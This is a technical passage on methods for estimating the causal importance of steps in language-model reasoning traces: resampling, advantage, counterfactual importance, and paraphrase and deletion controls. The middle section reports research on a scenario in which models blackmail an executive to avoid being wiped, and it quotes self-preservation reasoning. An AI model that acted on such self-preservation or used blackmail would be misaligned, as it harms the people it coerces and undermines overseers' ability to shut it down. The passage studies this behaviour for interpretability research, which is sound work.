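Each batch of continuations is used in two comparisons. The runs that start just after s₁ show what happens once the model has written s₁, and they are also the baseline for s₂.

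The restored text should consist of the model's original tokens. The experiments in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) ensure this by continuing from the stored token IDs, without converting them to text and back.

The length limit on continuations can affect the measured success rate. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, two small models attempted 89 problems from the MATH benchmark, and each continuation could contain 1,024 more tokens of reasoning. This limit reset at every cut, so a routine step could raise the success rate by leaving less work to do. Success rates sometimes jumped partway through a trace, but these jumps need not reflect breakthroughs in the reasoning. The reset also means that V before a step is no longer the average of V after it.

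As a control, the models also started over with as many tokens as the prefix and continuation combined. Only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model met the criteria for a prefix with value that a restart could not match, though in 84 of them the model never reached the required success rate. Still, continuing beat starting over in all nine cases that allowed an exact comparison, by a median of 31 percentage points. Limiting the total length of the trace, instead of the length of the continuation, would preserve the averaging rule for V.

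### Advantage over the average continuation

In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an action is the expected reward after taking it minus the expected reward beforehand. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use this as a measure of how important a reasoning step is:

A(s) = V(s) − V(before the step)

V before the step is an average over everything the model might write there, including s, so the advantages of all the possible steps, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero.

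The reward can be a correct answer or the answer that the original trace reached. Du and colleagues mostly use the original answer, because a step can also be decisive in leading a model to a wrong answer. In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a sign error and raised the chance of the trace's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Earlier in the same trace, the model had written that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That sentence looks almost interchangeable with the later one, but it had no effect. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than chance at best, and fell far short of the limit set by sampling noise.

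Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step, so their estimates are noisy. In the worst case, comparing the batches from two neighboring steps reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a change of 10 points would take about 392 continuations per step, and traces can have hundreds of steps.

They therefore assume that V stays level between jumps, so the estimate of a level that lasts 25 steps can use 1,250 continuations. They find the jumps with a *changepoint* algorithm, which chooses the set that best fits the counts after a penalty for each jump. They set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat traces produce a false jump. They call a step *consequential* if its jump exceeds 10 points with at least 95% probability and the jump can be located at that single step. Of 17,310 candidate jumps, 7,563 met these conditions.

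To check the method, they randomly split the continuations in half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps that qualified in one half also qualified in the other, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested each step separately. The method works less well when V rises gradually. In simulations with a steady rise over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time. Between 4% and 13% of the real series showed signs of such gradual changes, so this problem probably affects only a minority of the results.

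Only about 2% of the steps were consequential in the smallest model with its thinking mode off. The other 98% may still have mattered, because V includes the benefit of all the reasoning that the model is about to write. Du and colleagues found that 24% of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onward with the thinking mode off, and 61% with it on. They infer that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. That doesn't follow, because a model that needs 50 lines of algebra, and gets them right every time, also has a V close to one at the start. Forcing an immediate answer would help to distinguish this model from one that can answer correctly without the algebra.

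The same caution applies to their experiment with hints. They gave a model 100 posts about personal conflicts and asked whether each poster had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert who thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The hint clearly made the answer more predictable. But the model may still have needed to write something like "the expert thinks so" before it followed the expert, and if it wrote this in every run, the sentence would have no advantage.

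### Steps the model nearly always writes

The relation between advantage and the contrast between two steps is easy to derive. Suppose that the model writes s with probability p, and otherwise writes s′. Then

V(before the step) = p · V(s) + (1 − p) · V(s′)

A(s) = V(s) − p · V(s) − (1 − p) · V(s′)

= (1 − p) · [V(s) − V(s′)]

The advantage is the contrast multiplied by the probability that the model would have written something else. In the seating example, the contrast between the two steps was 0.485. If the model lists the cases 60% of the time, the advantage of listing them is 0.4 × 0.485 = 0.194. The table shows how the advantage changes with p while the contrast stays the same.

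| Chance that the model writes s | V before the step | Advantage of s | Expected alternatives in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.459 | 0.437 | 90 |
| 60% | 0.701 | 0.194 | 40 |
| 98% | 0.885 | 0.010 | 2 |

Du and colleagues prove the same formula for any number of alternatives, with V(s′) replaced by its average over all steps other than s. They also give an example of a necessary step with no advantage. A capable model evaluating a logical expression works out each part correctly in practically every run. An error in one part might make the answer wrong, but writing the correct value doesn't change the model's chance of success.

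They don't regard this as a flaw, and for some purposes it isn't one. For example, a step that two runs from the same prefix both contain can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. But we need the contrast to know whether the answer depends on the step's content. Dividing the advantage by 1 − p recovers the contrast in principle, but also magnifies the sampling error, by a factor of 50 when p is 0.98.

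### Alternatives with a different meaning

*Thought Anchors* estimates something closer to the contrast. It describes 100 continuations from before each sentence, from which the analysis keeps only those whose first sentence t differs in meaning from the original sentence s. The *counterfactual importance* of s compares the resulting answers with the answers after s:

Importance(s) = KL[ P(answer | t differs from s) ‖ P(answer | s) ]

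The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers all possible answers at once, but it is never negative, so a sentence that makes a correct solution more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely. Du and colleagues add that the divergence can rise because probability moves between two irrelevant answers.

The formula for advantage suggests that, without the filter, the method underestimates the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar words, because including runs that repeat s makes the two groups more alike. Apart from sampling noise, the unfiltered divergence can be at most 1 − p times the filtered one. The appendix to *Thought Anchors* suggests instead that the unfiltered method may overestimate the importance of these sentences.

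The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter model working on ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had the highest counterfactual importance. When the model had to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations appeared most important instead. Both results make sense if plans determine which calculations the model does, and those calculations make the answer available.

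In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20 but wrongly includes a leading zero. In the thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of the correct answer, 19, rose sharply at that point, long before the model had calculated anything. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise.

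The same continuations can show how a sentence affects later sentences. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of each of several later checks by about 25 to 32 percentage points. These are total effects, whereas suppressing the model's attention to a sentence is meant to isolate its direct effect. The two measures had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects.

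The filter depends on a similarity score. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector, and the score measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. *Thought Anchors* uses a threshold of 0.8, the median score between the original sentences and their replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different, whether or not their meaning has changed.

Such scores may also be poor at detecting the differences that matter in a calculation. "The boxes hold 24 eggs" and "The boxes hold 28 eggs" are nearly identical sentences, so a filter could easily treat the error as a repetition. The opposite mistake dilutes the effect. If a share m of the supposedly different replacements actually have the same content as s, and lead to the same answers, the measured contrast is

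V(s) − [m · V(s) + (1 − m) · V(s′)] = (1 − m) · [V(s) − V(s′)]

If m is 0.3, a contrast of 0.485 would appear as 0.34. A study can check for this shrinkage by repeating the analysis at several thresholds and having people read a sample of the pairs.

### Content that comes back

A filter on the next sentence doesn't stop the model from writing the same content two sentences later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as *resilience*, the number of times they have to remove a sentence's content before it stays away. Their algorithm works as follows:

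1. Cut the trace at the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the original one.
3. If the similarity exceeds the median, cut the trace at that new sentence and let the model continue again.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

They then calculate *counterfactual++ importance*, which is the same divergence as before but uses only comparison runs in which the content never appears after the cut.

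Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which an AI system learns from a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the system. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove in all four models. They disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a counterfactual++ importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, a divergence of that size corresponds to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. When Macar and colleagues filtered only the next sentence, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

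They conclude that these statements work more as justifications than as causes of the blackmail, though they call this a null result, not definitive evidence. Removing a statement about survival doesn't remove the motive, because a plan to threaten the executive unless he cancels the wipe already implies that the model is trying to survive.

The published divergences are also surprisingly small. With 100 runs on each side and a yes-or-no outcome that is neither rare nor nearly certain, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01. The published figures may pool many more runs. If they don't, the outcome must have hardly varied at those points, and no sentence there could have had much effect.

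### Redrawing a step or discarding the run

To obtain runs without the content, we can either resample a step whenever the content comes back, or let every run finish and discard those that contain it. These two methods can give very different results.

Suppose that after we remove a sentence, the model writes either *a* or *b* in its place, with equal probability. The removed content returns 90% of the time after *a* and 10% after *b*. When it does not return, the outcome we are studying, such as blackmail, occurs 80% of the time after *a* and 20% after *b*.

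If we redraw only the step at which the content returns, the earlier choice between a and b stands:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

If we discard whole runs, we keep 10% of the runs with a and 90% of the runs with b. Since a and b were equally common, b now makes up 90% of what remains:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The difference arises entirely because discarding runs selects for b, which makes the content less likely to return, and not from any effect of the content. Conditioning on a step is equivalent to intervening on it when the whole prefix is fixed, but here we condition on something that happens later. The figure of 0.26 is therefore correct for the runs in which the content happened not to return, but not for what the model would do if we kept the content out.

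Read literally, the published formula for counterfactual++ importance describes the method that gives 0.26, because it conditions on the absence of similar sentences at every later position. The algorithm in Macar and colleagues' appendix instead resamples from the point where the content returns, which is much closer to the method that gives 0.50.

Two details of the algorithm could still cause problems. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, and if the runs in which the content persisted are excluded from the analysis, some of the selection returns. With a limit of ten draws in the example, the content would persist in about 35% of the runs with a and almost none of those with b, and excluding those runs would give a result of 0.44. The algorithm also cuts the trace at the most similar sentence, which need not be the first similar one, so an earlier sentence with much the same content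 could stay in the text.

When sentences are redrawn, overlap can fail for the whole trace even if it holds at every step. The model could have written each new sentence at that point, but the trace as a whole may be very unlikely. If the model would omit the content only 10% of the time at each of five points, it would omit it at all five on its own about once in 100,000 runs.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

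Macar and colleagues also compared resampled sentences with sentences from other sources. They inserted sentences that might deter the model from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. In a second scenario, they did the same for *whistleblowing*, in which the model reports the executive's conduct to others. The sentences came from the researchers, other models, the same model in other contexts, and the same model at the point of insertion. For the last source, they sampled many candidates and kept those with the intended meaning.

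As mentioned earlier, only the resampled sentences had much effect on the outcome. Macar and colleagues also had the text just before and after each insertion classified by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan:

| Scenario and response | Handwritten | Another model | Same model, other context | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
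| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: changed plan | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: changed plan | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten ones. But in the blackmail scenario, it changed its plan almost as often after handwritten sentences as after resampled ones. The large difference in final outcomes must therefore arise mostly later in the trace, perhaps because the model returns to its original plan, or because the changes of plan differ in kind.

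These results may not show that off-policy edits give biased estimates. The model conditions only on the text, so a sentence has the same effect whether or not the model wrote it. The difference in effect must therefore come from what the inserted sentences say or where they appear.

One such difference is how specific the sentences are. In one published example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows the plain fact that only the executive can start the wipe, which leaves nothing definite to doubt. A resampled example, "However, that's speculative", rejects the specific theory that the executive's lover might have his passcode.

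The sentences may also appear at different points in the chain of thought. A researcher can insert an expression of doubt anywhere, but can get one by resampling only where the model sometimes produces one. At those points, the model may already be close to changing its answer. The comparison would be fairer if all four kinds of sentence followed exactly the same prefixes and a reader had matched them for meaning.

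In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text has weak effects because the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". If the model discounts a sentence because it didn't write it, the sentence's origin distorts the effect of the edit, but if the sentence is irrelevant, we should expect a small effect. The results for sentences from the same model favor irrelevance, since these had the right style and still had little effect in the wrong context.

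In another experiment, an AI agent that could see the model's token probabilities wrote the sentences, but they still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of each token. It could equally mean that the resampled sentences had more persuasive content.

The pattern also changes with the task. On mathematics problems, the model ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, although resampled sentences scored slightly higher on average for local effect (3.84 against 3.49 out of 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Foreign text can also have very large effects, as the injected hints did in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. In another comparison from 2026, inserted text usually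 changed models' behavior more than resampling did.

In the blackmail scenario, the near-zero effects of handwritten doubts probably understate the effect of the model's own doubts, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that off-policy edits underestimate the influence of reasoning.

### A sentence that predicts the answer

In their experiment on job interviews, Macar and colleagues spread their continuations over many traces instead of concentrating them on a few. For each of eight resumes and four types of name, they had Qwen3-8B write 500 traces about whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job, and continued each trace once from every sentence. They sorted the sentences for each resume into 32 clusters by meaning, and defined the effect of a cluster C as

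Effect(C) = average over sentences in C of [P(yes | text through the sentence) − P(yes | text before it)]

This is the average advantage of the sentences in the cluster. Each continuation ends in yes or no, so one continuation gives very little information about a single sentence, but the average can be fairly precise if the cluster is large.

Sentences such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview for all eight resumes, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences remind the model that it is not yet deciding whom to hire. For one resume, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Smaller effects may well be noise. For example, "The candidate is John Smith" had effects between −2.6 and +1.5 points on different resumes, though it is hard to see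 why it would affect the decision.

The model answered no in 99% of the traces that contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", so a simple correlation would rank it among the most important sentences. But its measured causal effect was minuscule, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it.

The sentence could still have a large effect on the decision despite its small advantage. If the model writes it 99% of the time once it reaches that point, its advantage is only 1% of the difference in outcome between it and the alternatives. Even if writing "yes" there would always reverse the decision, the advantage would be one percentage point. Garcia's experiments with explicit answer lines suggest that changing such a sentence can have a very large effect. The resume study shows only that the sentence rarely changes the course of an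 ordinary run.

The experiment also links these effects to bias. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for white men tended to raise the chance of an interview, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.25).

### The cost of resampling

The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has about 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 runs. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, the model generates about 30 million tokens to analyze one trace, and about 600 million for all 20. Macar and colleagues say that the main limitation of their approach is the compute it requires, and that it is currently better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. Wei and colleagues also object to the compute required, and add that resampling is less local than their own method because it replaces the later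 sentences whose origins they want to explain.

The compute required can also affect which traces a study includes. Du and colleagues excluded the 19% of thinking-mode responses that had more than 600 steps. The longest traces probably come from the hardest problems, where one would expect the reasoning to matter most.

Sampling fewer continuations per prefix takes less compute but gives much less precise estimates. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* uses eight. If four of the eight succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 78%. Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate of 68%. Small batches can still be useful for estimating averages over many prefixes, as in the resume study, but not for identifying individual steps.

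Resampling is harder still for agents that act on a computer, because the text doesn't record the full state of the machine. *MiRL* (2026) describes a way to rebuild that state by rerunning all the earlier commands in a fresh environment. The method accepts a prefix only if every command produces exactly the same output as before. Commands that depend on the time or the network are more likely to fail this check, so the accepted prefixes may come from unusually predictable tasks.

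### Content the model never omits

When the model almost always writes the same content, resampling provides little or no information about what would happen without it. If the model writes "24 eggs" in 999 runs out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 continuations will contain no alternative. *Thought Anchors* warns that its estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations differ from the original. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, getting ten would take about 10,000 runs for a single step.

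The few alternatives may also differ from ordinary runs in several ways at once. For example, the model may not multiply 4 by 6 because it misread the question or switched to another method. Comparing these runs with ordinary ones would give the effect of the multiplication relative to whatever the model did instead, not the effect of removing the multiplication while keeping the same approach.

A partial solution is to raise the temperature only for the replacement step, then return to the normal setting for the rest of the run. This produces more alternatives without changing how the model continues from each one, and the researcher can reweight them by their probabilities at the normal temperature. But at higher temperatures, more of the alternatives are steps that the model would almost never write at the normal setting, and these have the same overlap problem as edits. If the normal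 settings exclude every alternative, resampling at those settings cannot estimate the contrast, and the researcher has to insert text that the model would not have written.

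## Paraphrases as matched controls

When resampling can't produce the content a researcher wants to test, they can insert it by hand and use a paraphrase of the original step as a control. The same editor rewrites the step twice, once keeping its meaning and once changing it, and the researcher compares the results. The effects of the editing itself should cancel out, but often they don't, because models tend to resist inserted text mainly where it contradicts their own reasoning, and because rewording a step can change what a model does next even if the meaning stays the same.

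### The design and its assumptions

The original step in the egg problem is "4 boxes hold 4 × 6 = 24 eggs." An editor could write "With 6 eggs to a box, 4 boxes contain 24" as the control, and the same sentence with 28 as the edit. Suppose the model then gives its original answer at these rates:

| Step in the trace | Rate of the original answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 |
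| Edit with changed meaning | 0.60 |

The raw effect of the edit is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. The matched effect is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, because the paraphrase alone causes a drop of 0.10.

In the earlier notation for content and foreignness, the design measures Y(c′, 1) − Y(c, 1), and we want Y(c′, 0) − Y(c, 0). The two are equal if three assumptions hold:

- The paraphrase really keeps the meaning.
- Both rewrites look equally foreign to the model.
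- Foreignness shifts the outcome by the same amount whether or not the content has changed.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Suppose the model occasionally writes 28 itself, and then gives the original answer at a rate of only 0.40. The true effect of the content is then 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50. The matched effect of −0.20 is less than half that, and further from the truth than the raw effect. Foreignness lowers the rate by 0.10 when the number is right and raises it by 0.20 when the number is wrong, as we would expect if the model recalculates only when a typed number conflicts with its own.

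Let F(c) = Y(c, 1) − Y(c, 0) be the effect of foreignness on a step with content c. Then

Error of the raw effect = F(c′)

Error of the matched effect = F(c′) − F(c)

The control therefore improves the estimate only if F(c) has the same sign as F(c′) and is less than twice as large. In the example, the signs differ, so the error grows from 0.20 to 0.30. If a model completely ignored foreign text, it would give the same answers in both arms, and the matched effect would be zero no matter how much the model depends on its own steps.

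An unchanged answer after a harmless edit is also ambiguous. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes two edits to the premises of the same 345 problems, one that preserved the answer and one that changed it. Between an early and a late stage of training, accuracy rose from 79% to 97% after the answer-preserving edit and fell from 63% to 21% after the answer-changing edit. A model would produce this pattern if it increasingly ignored the edits, but also if the answer-changing problems were harder for it.

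Additivity also depends on the scale. If foreignness subtracts a constant from the probability, the three rates in the table imply that the model's own error would lead to a rate of 0.70. If it subtracts a constant from the log-odds, they imply 0.77, and the matched effect shrinks from −0.20 to −0.13.

### Rewriting the rewrite

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this idea for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They wanted to know how an attribute W of a response, such as positive sentiment, affects the score R. They asked GPT-4o to flip the attribute and change nothing else, but it also made other changes, such as correcting typos nearly every time.

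Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, flipping the attribute back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of response y with the attribute set to w. For a response that has the attribute,

Single-rewrite estimate = R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

Double-rewrite estimate = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

Reber and colleagues make two assumptions. The accidental changes come from the same distribution whichever way the editor flips the attribute, and the score is a sum A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where Z stands for features that rewriting never alters and ξ for those it may alter. With ξ₀ for the original text and ξ₁ and ξ₂ for the first and second rewrites, the estimates become

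Single: A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ₀) − B(ξ₁)

Double: A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁)

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average in the double-rewrite estimate, but not in the single-rewrite estimate, which uses the original text unchanged. Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is unbiased under these assumptions. They offer the theorem only as proof that imperfect rewrites can work in some situations.

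To test the method, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be close to zero. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Its second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2.0, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite average moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite average stayed near it.

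This tests the first assumption convincingly but additivity only weakly, because a review's first letter has little effect on its score with or without typos. The content of a reasoning step is much more likely to interact with the signs of editing.

To apply the method to a trace, the editor would change 24 to 28 and then change it back. Both versions would come from the same kind of instruction, so they should be closer in how much they reword the trace than a correction and a free paraphrase would be. The model could still recalculate after one version and not the other, and a second rewrite cannot fix that.

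Later work on reward models also uses rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewrites that it treats as approximate counterfactuals. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a pair of responses, adds a behavior to the lower-scoring one and removes it from the higher-scoring one. Editing in both directions is another way to cancel the editor's influence. If the behavior itself contributes τ to the score and any edit shifts the score by e, adding the behavior changes the score by τ + e and removing it changes the score by −τ + e, so half the difference between the two changes is τ. For reasoning traces, this would mean inserting errors into correct traces and correcting errors in wrong ones, which again assumes that e is the same in both directions.

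### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases as controls for edits to prompts. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. Without the paraphrase control, one would probably conclude that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

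They also found that the amount of rewording affects how often the answer changes. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%. They therefore matched each paraphrase to the targeted edit by the share of tokens changed. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests based on an earlier medical study were statistically significant. By the same standard, the language comparison by Resck and colleagues is poorly matched, because its paraphrases rewrote three quarters of the trace while its inserted mistakes changed a single word.

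The difference between 14.9% and 14.1% is not a matched effect, though, because both figures count changes from the original answer in any direction, and the two edits may have changed different answers. Subtracting flip rates can also hide a shift in one direction. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies from male to female, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B chose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, but the answer flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. For reasoning traces, it is therefore better to compare the probability of a particular answer after the edit and after the paraphrase than to subtract flip rates.

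Yang and colleagues add that a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, which would make the control too demanding. They read a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, which does not rule out a real effect.

### Seven edits in nine reasoning models

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the largest experiment comparing a paraphrase with other edits to reasoning, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They chose 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine of their open models could solve. They cut each model's own trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, applied one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times at temperature 0.6, which produced about 1.5 million continuations. They repeated the experiment with 231 science problems and 326 logic problems.

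They called a problem *majority-robust* if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The table gives their robustness scores for three of the models on the mathematics problems, with the edit at the earliest position.

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | EXAONE-Deep-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model adds a correct step | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Another model paraphrases the trace so far | 0.813 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
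| Random characters garble the last step | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| A Wikipedia paragraph replaces the last step | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.847 |
| Another model adds a wrong step | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Another model adds a false mathematical fact | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| The start of an unrelated trace replaces the last step | 0.918 | 0.487 | 0.966 |

The models usually recovered, whatever the edit. Larger models generally did better, and early edits did more damage than late ones. In a separate test on the logic problems, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B answered about 99% of the problems correctly after five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between one wrong step and the next. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% correct after one wrong step to 46% after five.

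To study how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. "Wait, hold on" was a typical response to the Wikipedia paragraph. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after most edits, with the largest increases after irrelevant or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

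Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, as did only 7.6% of the sentences the model wrote afterwards. Paraphrasing shortened the traces of seven of the nine models, by 22% to 62% on average. It also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit. When applied at the earliest position, it gave five of the nine models their lowest score across the seven edits.

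Suppose we used this paraphrase as the matched control for the false fact. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the matched effect would be

0.990 − 0.813 = +0.177

Taken at face value, this comparison would mean that inserting a false fact improves the model's accuracy by almost 18 points. But the two edits are a poor match, since the paraphrase rewrites everything up to the cut and the false fact adds only one statement. They also differ in how easily they can be detected from the models' internal activations. A simple classifier trained on those activations distinguished paraphrased traces from untouched ones with up to 99.6% accuracy, higher than for most other edits. Napa and colleagues found that models can hardly ever identify a single reworded step when asked, so a network can evidently represent a difference that the model does not report.

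### Why a faithful paraphrase is not neutral

Lost content probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.1 judged 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the original. If that rate is right and applies at every position, the remaining 7% could lower accuracy by at most 7 points, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost far more than that.

The rate may be too generous, however. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". Four model judges compared each altered passage with its source, first with nothing else changed and then with the surrounding text reworded. Rewording made the judges 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve the same altered claim. A short checklist, with items such as certainty and frequency, reduced these false approvals by 24 to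 76 points, though one judge still approved 19 of the 80 altered passages. A paraphrased trace is fully reworded, so a judge without such a checklist may well miss small changes in meaning.

These paraphrases tended to change how certain the reasoning sounded. In one published example, the model begins with "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and soon suggests there might be a simpler way. The paraphrase replaces this with "for simplicity, we can directly use N in our calculations". If hedges are part of the meaning, as they are on Kaliutau's checklist, the paraphrase changed the meaning and the first assumption fails. If they are only style, the paraphrase preserved the meaning but the model's behavior still changed. Either way, keeping every calculation does not make a rewrite causally neutral.

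Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy after paraphrasing to a loss of expressed doubt, which makes the models correct themselves less. Their direct evidence for this is fairly weak. When they added "Wait" after a paraphrase, robustness on the logic problems rose by 3 points at the earliest position and by 0.2 at the latest. Paraphrasing also shortened QwQ-32B's traces by 44% with almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics, so a terser and more confident style does not always reduce accuracy. It might do so in other models by making them finish before they have solved the problem.

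This also complicates the older use of paraphrasing to test for hidden information in a trace, since accuracy might drop only because the editor removed the hedges.

### What could match a deletion

A deletion has no paraphrase, so its control has to imitate the gap in another way, such as by removing other text of the same length. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, using summaries that one model had written for another to answer questions from. They replaced the correct answer in the summary with a mask token, or masked a random stretch of the same number of words. Masking the answer lowered the score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 37 to 65 points. Masking random words had effects ranging from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of 4. In every comparison, masking the answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points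 more than masking random words did, so the presence of the answer clearly mattered.

This difference cancels any constant effect of the mask but not, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an effect that depends on what the mask covers. On one dataset, they replaced the answer with five different strings, and the score ranged from 9.7 with the word "thing" to 21.6 with the usual mask token. They masked the random words only with the usual token, so it is unclear how much the matched difference would vary across strings.

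Fillers raise the same problem in reasoning traces. Garcia replaced the text that gave the answer with each of three fillers. Accuracy fell from 0.95 with the full trace to 0.75, 0.61 or 0.70, so the apparent effect of the answer text is 20, 34 or 25 points, depending on the filler. In another test, a small model followed a wrong answer at the end of the trace in 32 of 100 cases. When the sentence "The computation above confirms the reasoning" took the place of the wrong answer, the model gave that answer in none. This is good evidence that the position alone does not produce the wrong answer, but the replacement also adds a claim that the rest of the trace is correct.

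Longer, more natural filler brings in content of its own. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads several candidate solutions before answering. The placebo version replaced these candidates with similarly long solutions to unrelated problems. Of the model's 192 wrong answers in that version, 104 matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions.

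The choice of placeholder sometimes matters little, even when most steps are removed. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) compares deleting steps outright with replacing them with three kinds of placeholder, including the words "and then". With 80% of the steps pruned, accuracy was 74% with all four methods. With 90% pruned, it was 68% after deletion and 70% with "and then", a difference small enough to be noise.

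The other option is to delete an irrelevant step. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score reasoning, pairs deletions that leave a gap in the derivation with deletions that do not. The pairs match on difficulty, position and length but usually come from different questions, so confounding can remain, according to the benchmark's documentation. A researcher with access to the model could make both kinds of deletion in the same trace, one at a time.

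Even then, the second assumption fails, because deleting a necessary step leaves a visible gap and deleting an irrelevant one doesn't. That gap is both the missing content and the evidence of its removal, so no choice of irrelevant step can separate the two.

### A paraphrase by the model itself

A model's own paraphrase should fit the trace better than an outside editor's, especially if the researcher samples it from the original prefix and keeps only versions with an ordinary likelihood. Such a paraphrase would probably keep the hedges that von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases lost. Using the same model is not enough by itself, since the sentences that Macar and colleagues took from the same model in other contexts had little more effect than handwritten ones.

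But a control paraphrase should be as foreign to the model as the edit is, so a better paraphrase is not necessarily a better control. In the opening example, if the model's own paraphrase is so natural that it gives 0.90, as the original does, the matched effect becomes 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, the same as the raw effect. The changed step has to pass the same filter as the paraphrase. If the model never writes the changed content itself, only the paraphrase can pass. If it sometimes does, both can pass, and the comparison becomes a form of resampling.

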